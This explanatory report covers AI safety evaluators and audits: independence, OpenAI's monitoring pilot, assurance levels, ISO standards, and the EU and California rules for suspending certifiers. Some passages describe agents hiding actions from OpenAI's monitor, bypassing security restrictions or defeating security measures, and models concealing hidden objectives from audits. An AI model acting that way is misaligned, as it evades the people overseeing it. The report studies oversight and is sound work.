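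Anthropic's incidents show the danger of acting late. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The two companies it reached had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic acted sooner on its training environments. It froze all changes to them for about a month in April, flagged over 10% of the environments in use, and required each repaired one to pass a new review before it could return.

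A developer with a poor score has an incentive to report faults in the evaluator, and if any complaint were enough to suspend it, the developer could delay the tests indefinitely. Frequent suspensions also leave fewer results to compare over time. A company that sells an evaluator, however, has an incentive to call every fault minor. Criteria written in advance make it harder for either party to sway the decision to suspend.

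Suspending an evaluator also creates a gap in oversight, and how serious the gap is depends on what the evaluator was for. If a model has to pass the evaluation before release, the developer can either wait or release it with less evidence than before. Anthropic's external cyber evaluations were on hold for up to 39 days, during which outside testers could not use them to measure its unreleased models. Even when nothing is wrong, METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, so the results of a re-run can easily come after the release decision.

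Switching off a faulty evaluator that monitors a model in daily use is usually a mistake unless the model is switched off too. A monitor that catches 60% of misconduct is a poor basis for a claim of safety, but it is better than no monitor. The operator should stop citing the monitor's results as evidence but keep it running while preparing a replacement.

People can fill some gaps by reading outputs themselves. Reading 200 random outputs, as in the earlier test against a 5% limit, takes less than seven hours at two minutes per output. But showing that fewer than one output in 1,000 is harmful requires reading 2,995 outputs and finding none harmful, which takes about 100 hours for each model.

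## Standards for the organisations that evaluate and audit

A company that suspends, repairs and re-tests its own evaluator is still checking its own work. Outsiders who want to rely on the result need another organisation to check it, and a reason to trust that organisation. Laboratories and product certifiers have long had standards for this purpose, but organisations that evaluate AI have only begun to develop theirs.

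### What makes a check independent

A company can influence an outside check by paying for it, choosing the tests, limiting access or editing the report. It can also say it has fixed the faults without letting anyone confirm this.

Evaluators usually work under contract to the companies they evaluate. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit they are careful because they want companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic also supports.

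*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for auditors of the most advanced AI companies. It says that an auditor's payment should never depend on the result, which AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, also requires. Brundage and colleagues consider this insufficient, because an auditor may still want to please a client to get more work. In other fields, a client that supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees often counts as a threat to its independence. An auditor needs at least seven clients to keep each one below 15%. Brundage and colleagues think the threshold may have to be higher for frontier AI auditors, because there are so few frontier AI companies.

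Working for free makes an evaluator only partly independent of the company it investigates. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its August investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, but it depended on OpenAI for access to the premises and records.

An auditor that only reruns a company's tests can confirm the results but not whether those were the right tests. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures and pass marks, and companies to promise not to keep the test questions or train on them. Some evaluators already hide their questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes reserve sets of prompts that administrators can swap into AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Google DeepMind researchers write that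 Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts.

An auditor with black-box access to a model can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access adds all of them. At the end of 2025, most evaluators of frontier models had only the access that ordinary users have. Auditors also need documents, decision records and interviews with staff, because testing one product can mislead them about the company. The company's public chatbot may be well protected while a riskier model runs internally, or the company may change a safety filter soon after the test.

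Auditors also need enough time. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than human researchers'. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

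Companies have good reasons to remove some details from a public report, such as instructions for exploiting a security flaw, but readers still need to know whether the missing material affects the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) includes a similar statement about OpenAI's redactions.

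### The METR and Redwood pilot inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, OpenAI let two outside researchers, one each from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, examine the system that monitors its internal AI agents. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers worked on company devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

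The researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to bypass security restrictions and do anything that the person running them could do. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* adds that two settings could switch off monitoring for new agents. Neither news report describes an agent actually doing any of this.

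The researchers also estimated that only 75% to 94% of the agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. Any accuracy figure for the monitor therefore applies only to that share. A monitor that detects 80% of the misconduct in eligible traffic would detect 60% to 75% of all misconduct, assuming misconduct is equally common in eligible and ineligible traffic. That assumption would be false if an agent could choose the unmonitored route.

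OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not disclose those redactions, though they could in some earlier evaluations. Readers therefore can't tell whether anything important is missing. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, citing CNBC, reports that the pilot was never meant to provide full public transparency and that METR and Redwood expect more openness in future. It was reasonable to keep the exploits secret, but OpenAI could have done so and still let the evaluators say whether the summary had been redacted.

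OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. It is also unclear from the statement whether any of the vulnerabilities lay outside those safeguards. A certifier should treat the vulnerabilities as unrepaired until someone independent has tried the original exploits and variations on them against the patched system, because a patch may block only the reported version.

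### Four assessors with different terms

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. The table draws on the terms thezvi collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

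| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A single training run; the scope of a second assessment is not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
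| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's publication terms are better than the summer pilot's. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined.

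The assessors have much less access than an OpenAI employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors has access to the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company often approves the individual members of assessment teams. According to thezvi, the main omission is that no assessor will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

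OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The claim about standards is only partly convincing, because AEF-1 already covers payment, conflicts of interest and the auditor's freedom to choose methods. METR had also described in October the access such work ideally needs, including access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's.

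Transluce's assessment is the most relevant to automated evaluators because it covers OpenAI's tests as well as its models. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, including examining how evaluation results inform release decisions.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers can learn little about how thorough a check was from the word "audit". Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence an audit's conclusions warrant. A thorough audit may establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high level doesn't mean that the company is safe. The costs in the table are the paper's own estimates and are very uncertain.

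| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety classifiers on and off; some internal documents | Testing found no glaring faults in this system | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the documents |
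| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, safety documents, staff from several departments | The company's own evaluations are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and their internals, continuous monitoring, any process or decision | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception; tampering with the monitoring itself |
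| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company is complying, even if it has tried hard to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

The first two levels can detect mistakes and negligence but are unlikely to detect fraud. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company reports without checking it, which could include the error rates of its judges. An AAL-2 auditor reproduces a sample of the company's evaluations and checks that the audited model is the one in use. For a judge, reproducing a sample should mean having people relabel some of the outputs.

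In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year, given investment in methods and in protecting trade secrets. They described AAL-3 as at least very difficult at the time and AAL-4 as infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

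The OpenAI pilot doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Its researchers could read internal code, which is deeper access than AAL-1 requires, but two people spent three weeks on one system. Their findings support conclusions about that system but few about the company as a whole. Apollo's four-month assessment is closer to AAL-2, although an AAL-2 auditor would also examine company-wide practices.

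Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, and all three organisations would benefit from greater demand for audits. The levels are still useful as a vocabulary, but an outside body should decide which level a company needs.

### What the ISO standards require of an evaluator

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the general standards for testing, certification and accreditation. The table covers only the editions it names. Standards change, so readers should check the edition, which is normally listed on the certificate of accreditation.

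| Standard | Who must follow it | What it requires that bears on an automated evaluator | What it does not require |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025:2017 | Testing laboratories | Validate methods developed in-house, estimate uncertainty and compare results with other laboratories where possible | Any minimum sensitivity or specificity |
| ISO/IEC 17065:2012 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Obtain competent testing and have someone who did not do the evaluation make the decision | Any particular AI test or pass mark |
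| ISO/IEC 17011:2017 | Accreditation bodies | Assess a laboratory's or certifier's competence for a stated scope, and reassess it at least every five years | Approval of individual scores or models |
| ISO/IEC 17043:2023 | Organisers of proficiency tests | Supply suitable and consistent test items, justify the reference values and guard against collusion | Any particular set of AI cases |
| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | Bodies that audit and certify AI management systems | Use auditors who understand AI, on top of the general rules for certifying management systems | Any testing of a model or judge |

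ISO/IEC 17025 is the most useful of these for checking a judge. If a laboratory writes a judge's instructions, the judge is an in-house method and the laboratory must validate it. A laboratory must also validate a standard method for any use outside its intended scope. Applied to judges, this second rule would cover many of the failures on new models and attacks.

The same standard requires a laboratory that reports a pass or fail to document its decision rule, including how it allows for uncertainty. For example, if a laboratory found a corrected harm rate of 4%, with an interval of 2% to 7%, and the limit was 5%, it would have to state whether its rule compares the limit with the estimate or with the top of the interval. It would also have to state how much risk of a wrong pass the rule accepts.

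ISO/IEC 42006 is the only one of the five standards written specifically for AI, and the easiest to misread. It sets requirements for the auditors who check companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI responsibly. A company can earn that certificate by having sound policies, assigned responsibilities and a working process for handling risks. The certificate is not evidence that a particular model resists jailbreaks, or that the judge used to measure its resistance was accurate.

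National accreditation bodies, including ANAB in the United States, have already accredited certifiers to audit AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that the industry create an accreditation programme for audits of frontier models and their developers. The lack of such a programme complicates their timetable, because they also want accredited organisations to carry out AAL-2 audits.

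A laboratory's accreditation covers only the tests listed in its scope. A laboratory accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 for software security testing may have no assessed competence in grading harmful text. Anyone who relies on its AI results should check that the scope lists the specific method and ask for the automated judge's error rates, because accreditation does not guarantee that they are low enough to support the claim.

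### Scoring the same hidden cases

A proficiency test shows whether laboratories get the right answer when they don't know it in advance. The organiser sends each laboratory the same material and compares its results with a reference value. Water laboratories, for example, might all measure the lead in samples from one batch.

For AI judges, the organiser could collect 1,000 stored outputs from several models and have experts label them privately. Each laboratory would score them with its usual evaluator and return its labels, along with its estimate of the harmful rate. A common measure of performance is

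z = (laboratory's result − reference value) / σ,

where σ is the spread the organiser considers acceptable and sets in advance. A z between −2 and 2 is usually satisfactory, one beyond 3 in either direction is unsatisfactory, and anything in between is a warning.

Suppose experts find 100 of the 1,000 outputs harmful, a rate of 10%, and the organiser sets σ at 1.5 percentage points. Four hypothetical laboratories report their flagged rates without correction.

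| Laboratory | Reported rate | z | Harmful outputs flagged (of 100) | Harmless outputs flagged (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.5% | 0.3 | 92 | 13 |
| B | 10.0% | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 14.0% | 2.7 | 95 | 45 |
| D | 5.0% | −3.3 | 48 | 2 |

Laboratory B has a perfect z even though it missed 40 harmful outputs, because 40 false alarms offset them in the total. Laboratory C gets a warning even though it caught the most harmful outputs. An organiser should therefore grade sensitivity and specificity separately. It also needs many harmful cases, since even 100 leave an interval of about 85% to 96% around laboratory A's sensitivity of 92%.

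In some fields, the organiser uses the participants' average as the reference value. This would be risky for AI judges because the coin-flip study found that they tend to make the same mistakes. If all the laboratories used similar judges, grading against the average would reward the shared error and penalise any laboratory that had noticed it. The reference labels should come from people, and the organiser should leave disputed cases out of the grading or report them separately.

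Participants could also cheat by having staff read the cases instead of relying on the evaluator. The organiser can make this harder by using many cases, setting a short deadline and hiding the cases among routine work. The organiser also needs new cases for each round, because the old ones may leak into the training data of later evaluators.

A round that uses stored outputs tests only the grading. A second kind of round could give each laboratory the same frozen model and let it use its own prompts, attacks and harness. The results would be closer to what a certifier buys but harder to interpret. A laboratory might report little harm because its judge missed it or because its attacks were weak, and running both kinds of round would help to separate these causes.

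In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's public models and published the results. This gave each company an outside view of its models. However, the two companies did not score a common set of hidden cases with reference labels, so the exercise could not show whose evaluators were more accurate. Gao's comparison of four judges used a single set of human-labelled replies, but one researcher ran all four judges, so it tested the judges and not the laboratories that might use them.

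### Claims that outputs cannot prove

A laboratory could pass every proficiency test and still certify a claim that its method cannot establish. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that regulators already ask for such claims. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, or measure its bias, but they cannot show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during the test produces the same outputs as a model without one.

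Seth and Sankarapu place access on a five-step scale: the model's behaviour, documents about it, some of its internals, all of its internals, and access embedded in the state. For each law or guideline, they compare the access that its evidence implicitly requires with the access that independent evaluators routinely get. The "audit gap" is the difference between the two. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, has one of the worst ratings because it addresses catastrophic risks but lacks the third-party safety checks that were in an earlier bill. Singapore's AI Verify has the best rating because many of its claims are narrow enough to test.

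The ratings are less well supported than the central argument. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of their 21 entries against the primary legal text, and they acknowledge that it takes judgement to decide what access evaluators should be able to get. They also used voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025 to determine what access is available, and left out one-off arrangements. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 go further in some respects, but they are voluntary and cover one company.

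The argument is also strongest for a model that conceals its objective perfectly. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a hidden objective. If an audit caught seven of them, the same share as in one of Anthropic's planted-fault exercises, and flagged no harmless models, three of the 93 models that passed would have a hidden objective. The risk for a model that passed would then be about 3%, down from 10%. If all ten recognised the audit and behaved well, all 100 would pass and the risk would still be 10%. A pass is therefore evidence that a model has no hidden objective only if the audit can catch models that do, and an auditor often can't tell whether it can.

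Seth and Sankarapu propose adding three kinds of evidence from inside the model. First, a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, would predict whether the property is present. The auditor would then disable the components that seem responsible and see whether the behaviour changes. Finally, comparing the model before and after safety training would show whether the training had produced the mechanism. An independent verifier would reproduce all three in a secure computing environment and publish the outcome, even a failure.

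Seth and Sankarapu cite earlier work in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, about 9% of such a probe's flags would be correct. They consider parts of the full method practical for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for those with more than 400 billion.

They think the strongest objection to their proposal is that this evidence might be just as fragile as behavioural tests. A developer could train a model to satisfy the probe without making it safer. Requiring three kinds of evidence to agree makes this harder, but all three could still miss the mechanism that matters. If the pilot fails, they want regulators to ask for narrower claims.

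### Why an imperfect audit can still be worth having

Outside checks can be useful without proving that a model is safe. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers fixed before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes this kind of work, including how CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The METR and Redwood pilot found real weaknesses despite its short duration and restrictive terms. A fault that an auditor can demonstrate is valid evidence regardless of who paid for the audit, but the reliability of a clean result depends on the auditor's skill, access and freedom to report.

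The pilot also suggests an alternative to some of the claims that outputs can't prove. A company can claim that its monitoring would catch its agents if they misbehaved, instead of claiming that they have no hidden objectives. Outsiders can test this by trying to evade the monitoring, as METR and Redwood did. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such safeguards limit risk even if the model is misaligned, but point out that some laws concern the model itself.

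An imperfect audit does harm when people treat a pass as a guarantee and relax other precautions. Financial auditing has had this problem for decades, because the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. Making audits compulsory could worsen the problem. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement. Bauer-Kahan disagrees, arguing that strong legal requirements can prevent tests done just for show. Both could be right, depending on whether the law sets rules for access and publication or only requires an audit.

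Careful wording in certificates would prevent some false reassurance. A certificate stating that a model "has no hidden objectives" claims more than any current audit can show. An auditor could justifiably state, for example, that four months of testing, with access to training data and some of the model's internals, found no hidden objective, and that the same method had found seven of ten planted faults. Readers could then judge how far to trust a clean result and which other safeguards the company still needed.

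## Suspending a certifier and deciding what happens to its certificates

Even a carefully worded certificate is worth little if its issuer turns out to be incompetent or to have a stake in the result. Someone then has to decide whether the issuer may keep certifying systems and whether the systems it has already certified may stay on the market. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on both questions. California passed two laws in September 2026 that deal mainly with the first, but state officials still have to write most of the detailed rules.

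### Which AI systems need a notified body

The AI Act calls its certifiers notified bodies. They assess whether certain products, including some AI systems, meet legal requirements. A member state designates and supervises them through a national office called the notifying authority.

Few AI systems need a notified body. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the developer of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, may check its own system if it has fully applied the official technical standards. If it has not, or if no such standards exist, it needs a notified body. AI used as a safety component in a lift or a medical device goes through the same outside check as the product, if the product needs one. Developers of most other high-risk systems, including those that sort job applications or score borrowers, assess their own work. A general-purpose model such as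 GPT-6 Astra does not need a notified body's certificate, so these rules do not cover most of the scores that developers publish about frontier models.

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July also postponed the duties that make a certificate necessary. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. The rules for suspending a notified body have applied since August 2025, well before most developers will need a certificate, and no suspension under them has come to light. The Commission's NANDO database lists the bodies that member states have designated and what each may assess, so anyone relying on a certificate can check its issuer there.

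### From a doubt to a decision

Article 36 of the EU AI Act gives a notifying authority grounds to act against a notified body that no longer meets the requirements of Article 31 (on matters such as independence, competence, staff and procedures) or that is failing to fulfil its obligations.

If an authority has sufficient reason to suspect either of these, it must investigate without delay. It must tell the body the objections and let the body respond. If the authority concludes that the suspicion was right, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's designation, depending on how serious the failure is. A restriction could, for example, stop a body from certifying biometric systems but let it continue to certify medical devices.

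The right to respond matters because developers and competitors may have their own reasons for complaining about a certifier. But Article 36 sets no deadline for the investigation and provides no power to suspend the body during it, so a body under suspicion can keep issuing certificates. An operator who suspects a serious fault in an evaluator should stop using it before the fault is confirmed. Treating bodies and evaluators differently is defensible, because suspending a body harms all its clients, including those whose systems the suspected fault did not affect. However, a faulty evaluator can then stay in use until the investigation ends, unless the body voluntarily stops using it.

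A member state may also be slow to act against a body it designated. According to the European Commission's *Article 37* page, the Commission must, where necessary, investigate whenever there is reason to doubt a body's competence or compliance with the rules, and the national authority must provide the relevant information on request. If the Commission finds that the body falls short, it asks the member state to correct the problem. The Commission may restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation only if the state fails to do so, and it must use an implementing act, which first goes to a committee of national representatives. Article 37 sets no deadline for any of these steps, so the power is better suited to dealing with a stubborn member state than to an emergency.

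### A suspension on 2 May 2028

Suppose a notifying authority finds that a body has been certifying biometric systems with a faulty evaluator and doesn't have the staff to fix it. The authority suspends the body on 2 May 2028 and notifies the Commission and the other member states the next day.

| Deadline | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May (10 days after the suspension) | The notified body | Tell the developers whose systems it certified |
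| 2 June (one month after the suspension) | The notifying authority | Confirm that the affected certificates involve no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and set a timetable for fixing the problem |
| 2 August (three months after the suspension) | Each developer, if the suspended body can't look after its certificates | Confirm in writing that another notified body is temporarily doing so |
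| 3 August (three months after the notification) | The notifying authority | Report on how the suspension affects the certificates |

The 2 June and 2 August deadlines apply to alternative ways of keeping a certificate valid. If by 2 June the authority confirms that there is no risk and gives its timetable, the certificates remain valid and developers do not need to find a replacement body.

Otherwise, the authority can confirm that the body will not issue, amend or reissue any relevant certificates during the suspension, and state whether the body can still monitor existing ones. If it can, those certificates remain valid and the body stays responsible for them. If it can't, each developer has until 2 August to arrange for another body to take over. Article 36 sets no deadline for the authority's statement, but the developers' three months run from the date of suspension. If the authority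 took ten weeks to decide, developers would have about three weeks to find a replacement.

A certificate that meets neither set of conditions does not remain valid. The authority has a month to confirm that there is no risk, which suggests that certificates remain valid until then, but Article 36 does not state this explicitly. It also does not require anyone to tell the businesses and public offices that use the certified systems about the suspension. To avoid disputes later, a developer should tell its customers as soon as it hears from the suspended body.

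Two months before its report on the certificates is due, the authority may have to confirm that there is no risk. Whether it can do so responsibly depends on the error limit stated in the certificates. Suppose the body has certified 40 systems. At the reading speed assumed earlier, testing a 5% limit takes about seven hours per system, or 270 hours in all, which two people could do in a month. Testing a limit of one error in 1,000 takes about 100 hours per system, or 4,000 in all, which would take roughly 23 people working full-time for a month.

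Rechecking is possible only if the outputs still exist. The authority must ensure that someone keeps the body's files and must make them available to other national authorities on request.

### Withdrawal, closure and unduly issued certificates

When an authority withdraws a body's designation, that body will not return to look after its certificates, and the conditions are stricter. The table also covers bodies that close by choice and certificates that a body should never have issued.

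| What has happened | How long the certificates can last | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The authority suspends or restricts the designation | Until the suspension or restriction ends | Either the no-risk confirmation with a timetable, or a halt to new certificates with someone able to look after the old ones |
| The authority withdraws the designation | Nine months, with possible extensions | The authority in the developer's own country confirms that there is no risk, and another notified body takes immediate responsibility and completes its assessment within 12 months |
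| The body stops this work by its own decision | Nine months | Another notified body takes responsibility in writing and completes a full assessment by the end of that period, before issuing new certificates |
| The body issued the certificate unduly | Until a deadline that the notifying authority sets | None: the body has to suspend or withdraw the certificate |

After a suspension, the authority that supervises the notified body can confirm for each of its certificates that there is no risk. After a withdrawal, the authorities in the developers' home countries do this instead. A body with clients in six countries would need six authorities to decide, and they might disagree.

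If the authority in the example had withdrawn the designation on 2 May 2028 instead of suspending it, qualifying certificates would last until 2 February 2029. The replacement body would have until 2 May 2029 to complete its assessment, so a developer whose assessment took more than nine months would need an extension. The authority in the developer's country can grant extensions of three months at a time, up to "12 months in total". As worded, the limit seems to apply only to the extensions, which would allow a certificate to remain valid until 2 February 2030, 21 months after its issuer lost its designation. If the limit covers the whole period, the certificate would expire on 2 May 2029, and a developer should plan for that earlier date.

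A body that expects to lose its designation might get its clients easier terms by closing first, since the rule on voluntary closure does not mention a no-risk confirmation. But it must give a year's notice of a planned closure, and the authority must still withdraw its designation afterwards. The withdrawal obliges the authority to review the body's certificates, so past mistakes can still be found after the body closes.

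The rule on unduly issued certificates matters most when an evaluator is faulty, but Article 36 does not define "unduly issued". In the earlier look-back, system C turned out to exceed the limit, so its certificate was clearly wrong, but there was no way to decide whether systems B and E exceeded it. If "unduly issued" means that the system did not meet the requirement, B and E can keep their certificates until someone proves that they fail. If it means that the evidence never justified a certificate, both should lose them.

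The second meaning fits better with what a certificate states, and it gives certifiers a reason to keep records. But the Act's stated purpose for cancelling these certificates is to ensure that systems on the market continue to comply with the law, which suggests that the test is whether the system itself complies. An authority could reasonably follow the certifier in that example by putting B and E on hold and withdrawing only C's certificate.

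### California's auditors

California regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 lets those with proven expertise apply for designation as an independent verification organisation (IVO). The state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes.

The full text of the second law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires an applicant to submit evidence of its competence and the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. An automated evaluator would fall under at least one of these. The law does not require the evaluator's error rates, but the agency writes the application requirements and could add them. The agency must also consider an applicant's technical staff and its independence from the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies a market rate but can't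 accept a fee that depends on the result.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These have to take six matters into account:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentation in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that reasonably calls the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence into question
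- lapses in cybersecurity

SB 813 leaves the agency to decide how serious a failure must be and how an IVO can respond. It also has no equivalent of the EU's rules on existing certificates, partly because the final law does not create certificates. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill would have let approved private organisations certify AI models and later decertify them, and would have created a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Legislators dropped both ideas. Suspending an IVO therefore cancels nothing automatically, and a developer could keep citing the IVO's old report. The agency should at least publish its reasons for the suspension, so that readers can judge whether they affect earlier reports, and require the IVO to tell its clients.

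AB 1405 has more precise rules about conduct. According to Mondaq's summary, from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit in California without registering. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not take on work if a financial or personal interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was materially responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit.

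Auditors must report the scope, results and limitations of each audit, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. They must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which would make a look-back much easier if "supporting documents" includes the scored outputs. If the agency confirms that an auditor has broken the rules, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the state's attorney general.

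### The order that moved the deadlines

Nine days after signing the two laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order to speed them up. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites, among other reasons, AI agents that had worked to defeat their developers' security measures. SB 813 gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its requirements for IVOs and its suspension procedures, and the order moved that deadline forward to 1 May 2027. Until then, no organisation can apply, so California has no IVO to suspend.

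The date for the auditor registry is less certain, because Mondaq gives both 1 May 2027 and 1 December 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) also gives December for the main work on the registry, so the later date is probably correct. Mondaq says registration becomes compulsory on 1 January 2029, so it would be optional for a little over a year.

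The order also called for advice on stronger rules by 16 November. The possibilities under review included an emergency shut-off for frontier models and independent monitors inside AI laboratories (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). The agency prepared the resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. Newsom presented it in Washington on 18 November. The experts were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

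The report recommends making the voluntary scheme compulsory. The state would set minimum standards, and developers of large models would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and use. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, IVOs would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or technical expertise. The report also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose. That would ease the pressure on auditors to please their clients, because a company couldn't punish an auditor by hiring another. The company could still make the auditor's work difficult by being slow to grant access.

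UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu news agency, adds that licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. Under SB 813, by contrast, an IVO can redact its annual report to protect trade secrets or security, but must explain the redactions where possible and keep the full version for five years. With unredacted findings, a regulator could see which evaluator produced a result and ask how accurate it is. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that the recommendations aim to ensure that auditors assess risks accurately and do not merely perform "regulatory theater".

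The report's proposed shutdown power would work faster than any of the procedures for suspending a certifier. State officials could halt a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the order would stand while a court reviewed it. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. A regulator with this power would have less need to suspend an auditor as an emergency measure, because it could act directly against the dangerous model.

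None of this is binding unless the legislature passes it. Members can propose bills from 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. His statement, as CalMatters quotes it, does not mention licensing auditors.

### Illinois and the White House accord

Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, with the audits due to start in 2028. California has so far set rules for auditors but left audits optional. Compulsory annual audits make it more urgent to settle what happens to a suspended auditor's work, because a developer whose auditor is suspended mid-year must still meet the requirement. Regulators will need to decide whether a replacement may use the first auditor's test results or has to start again.

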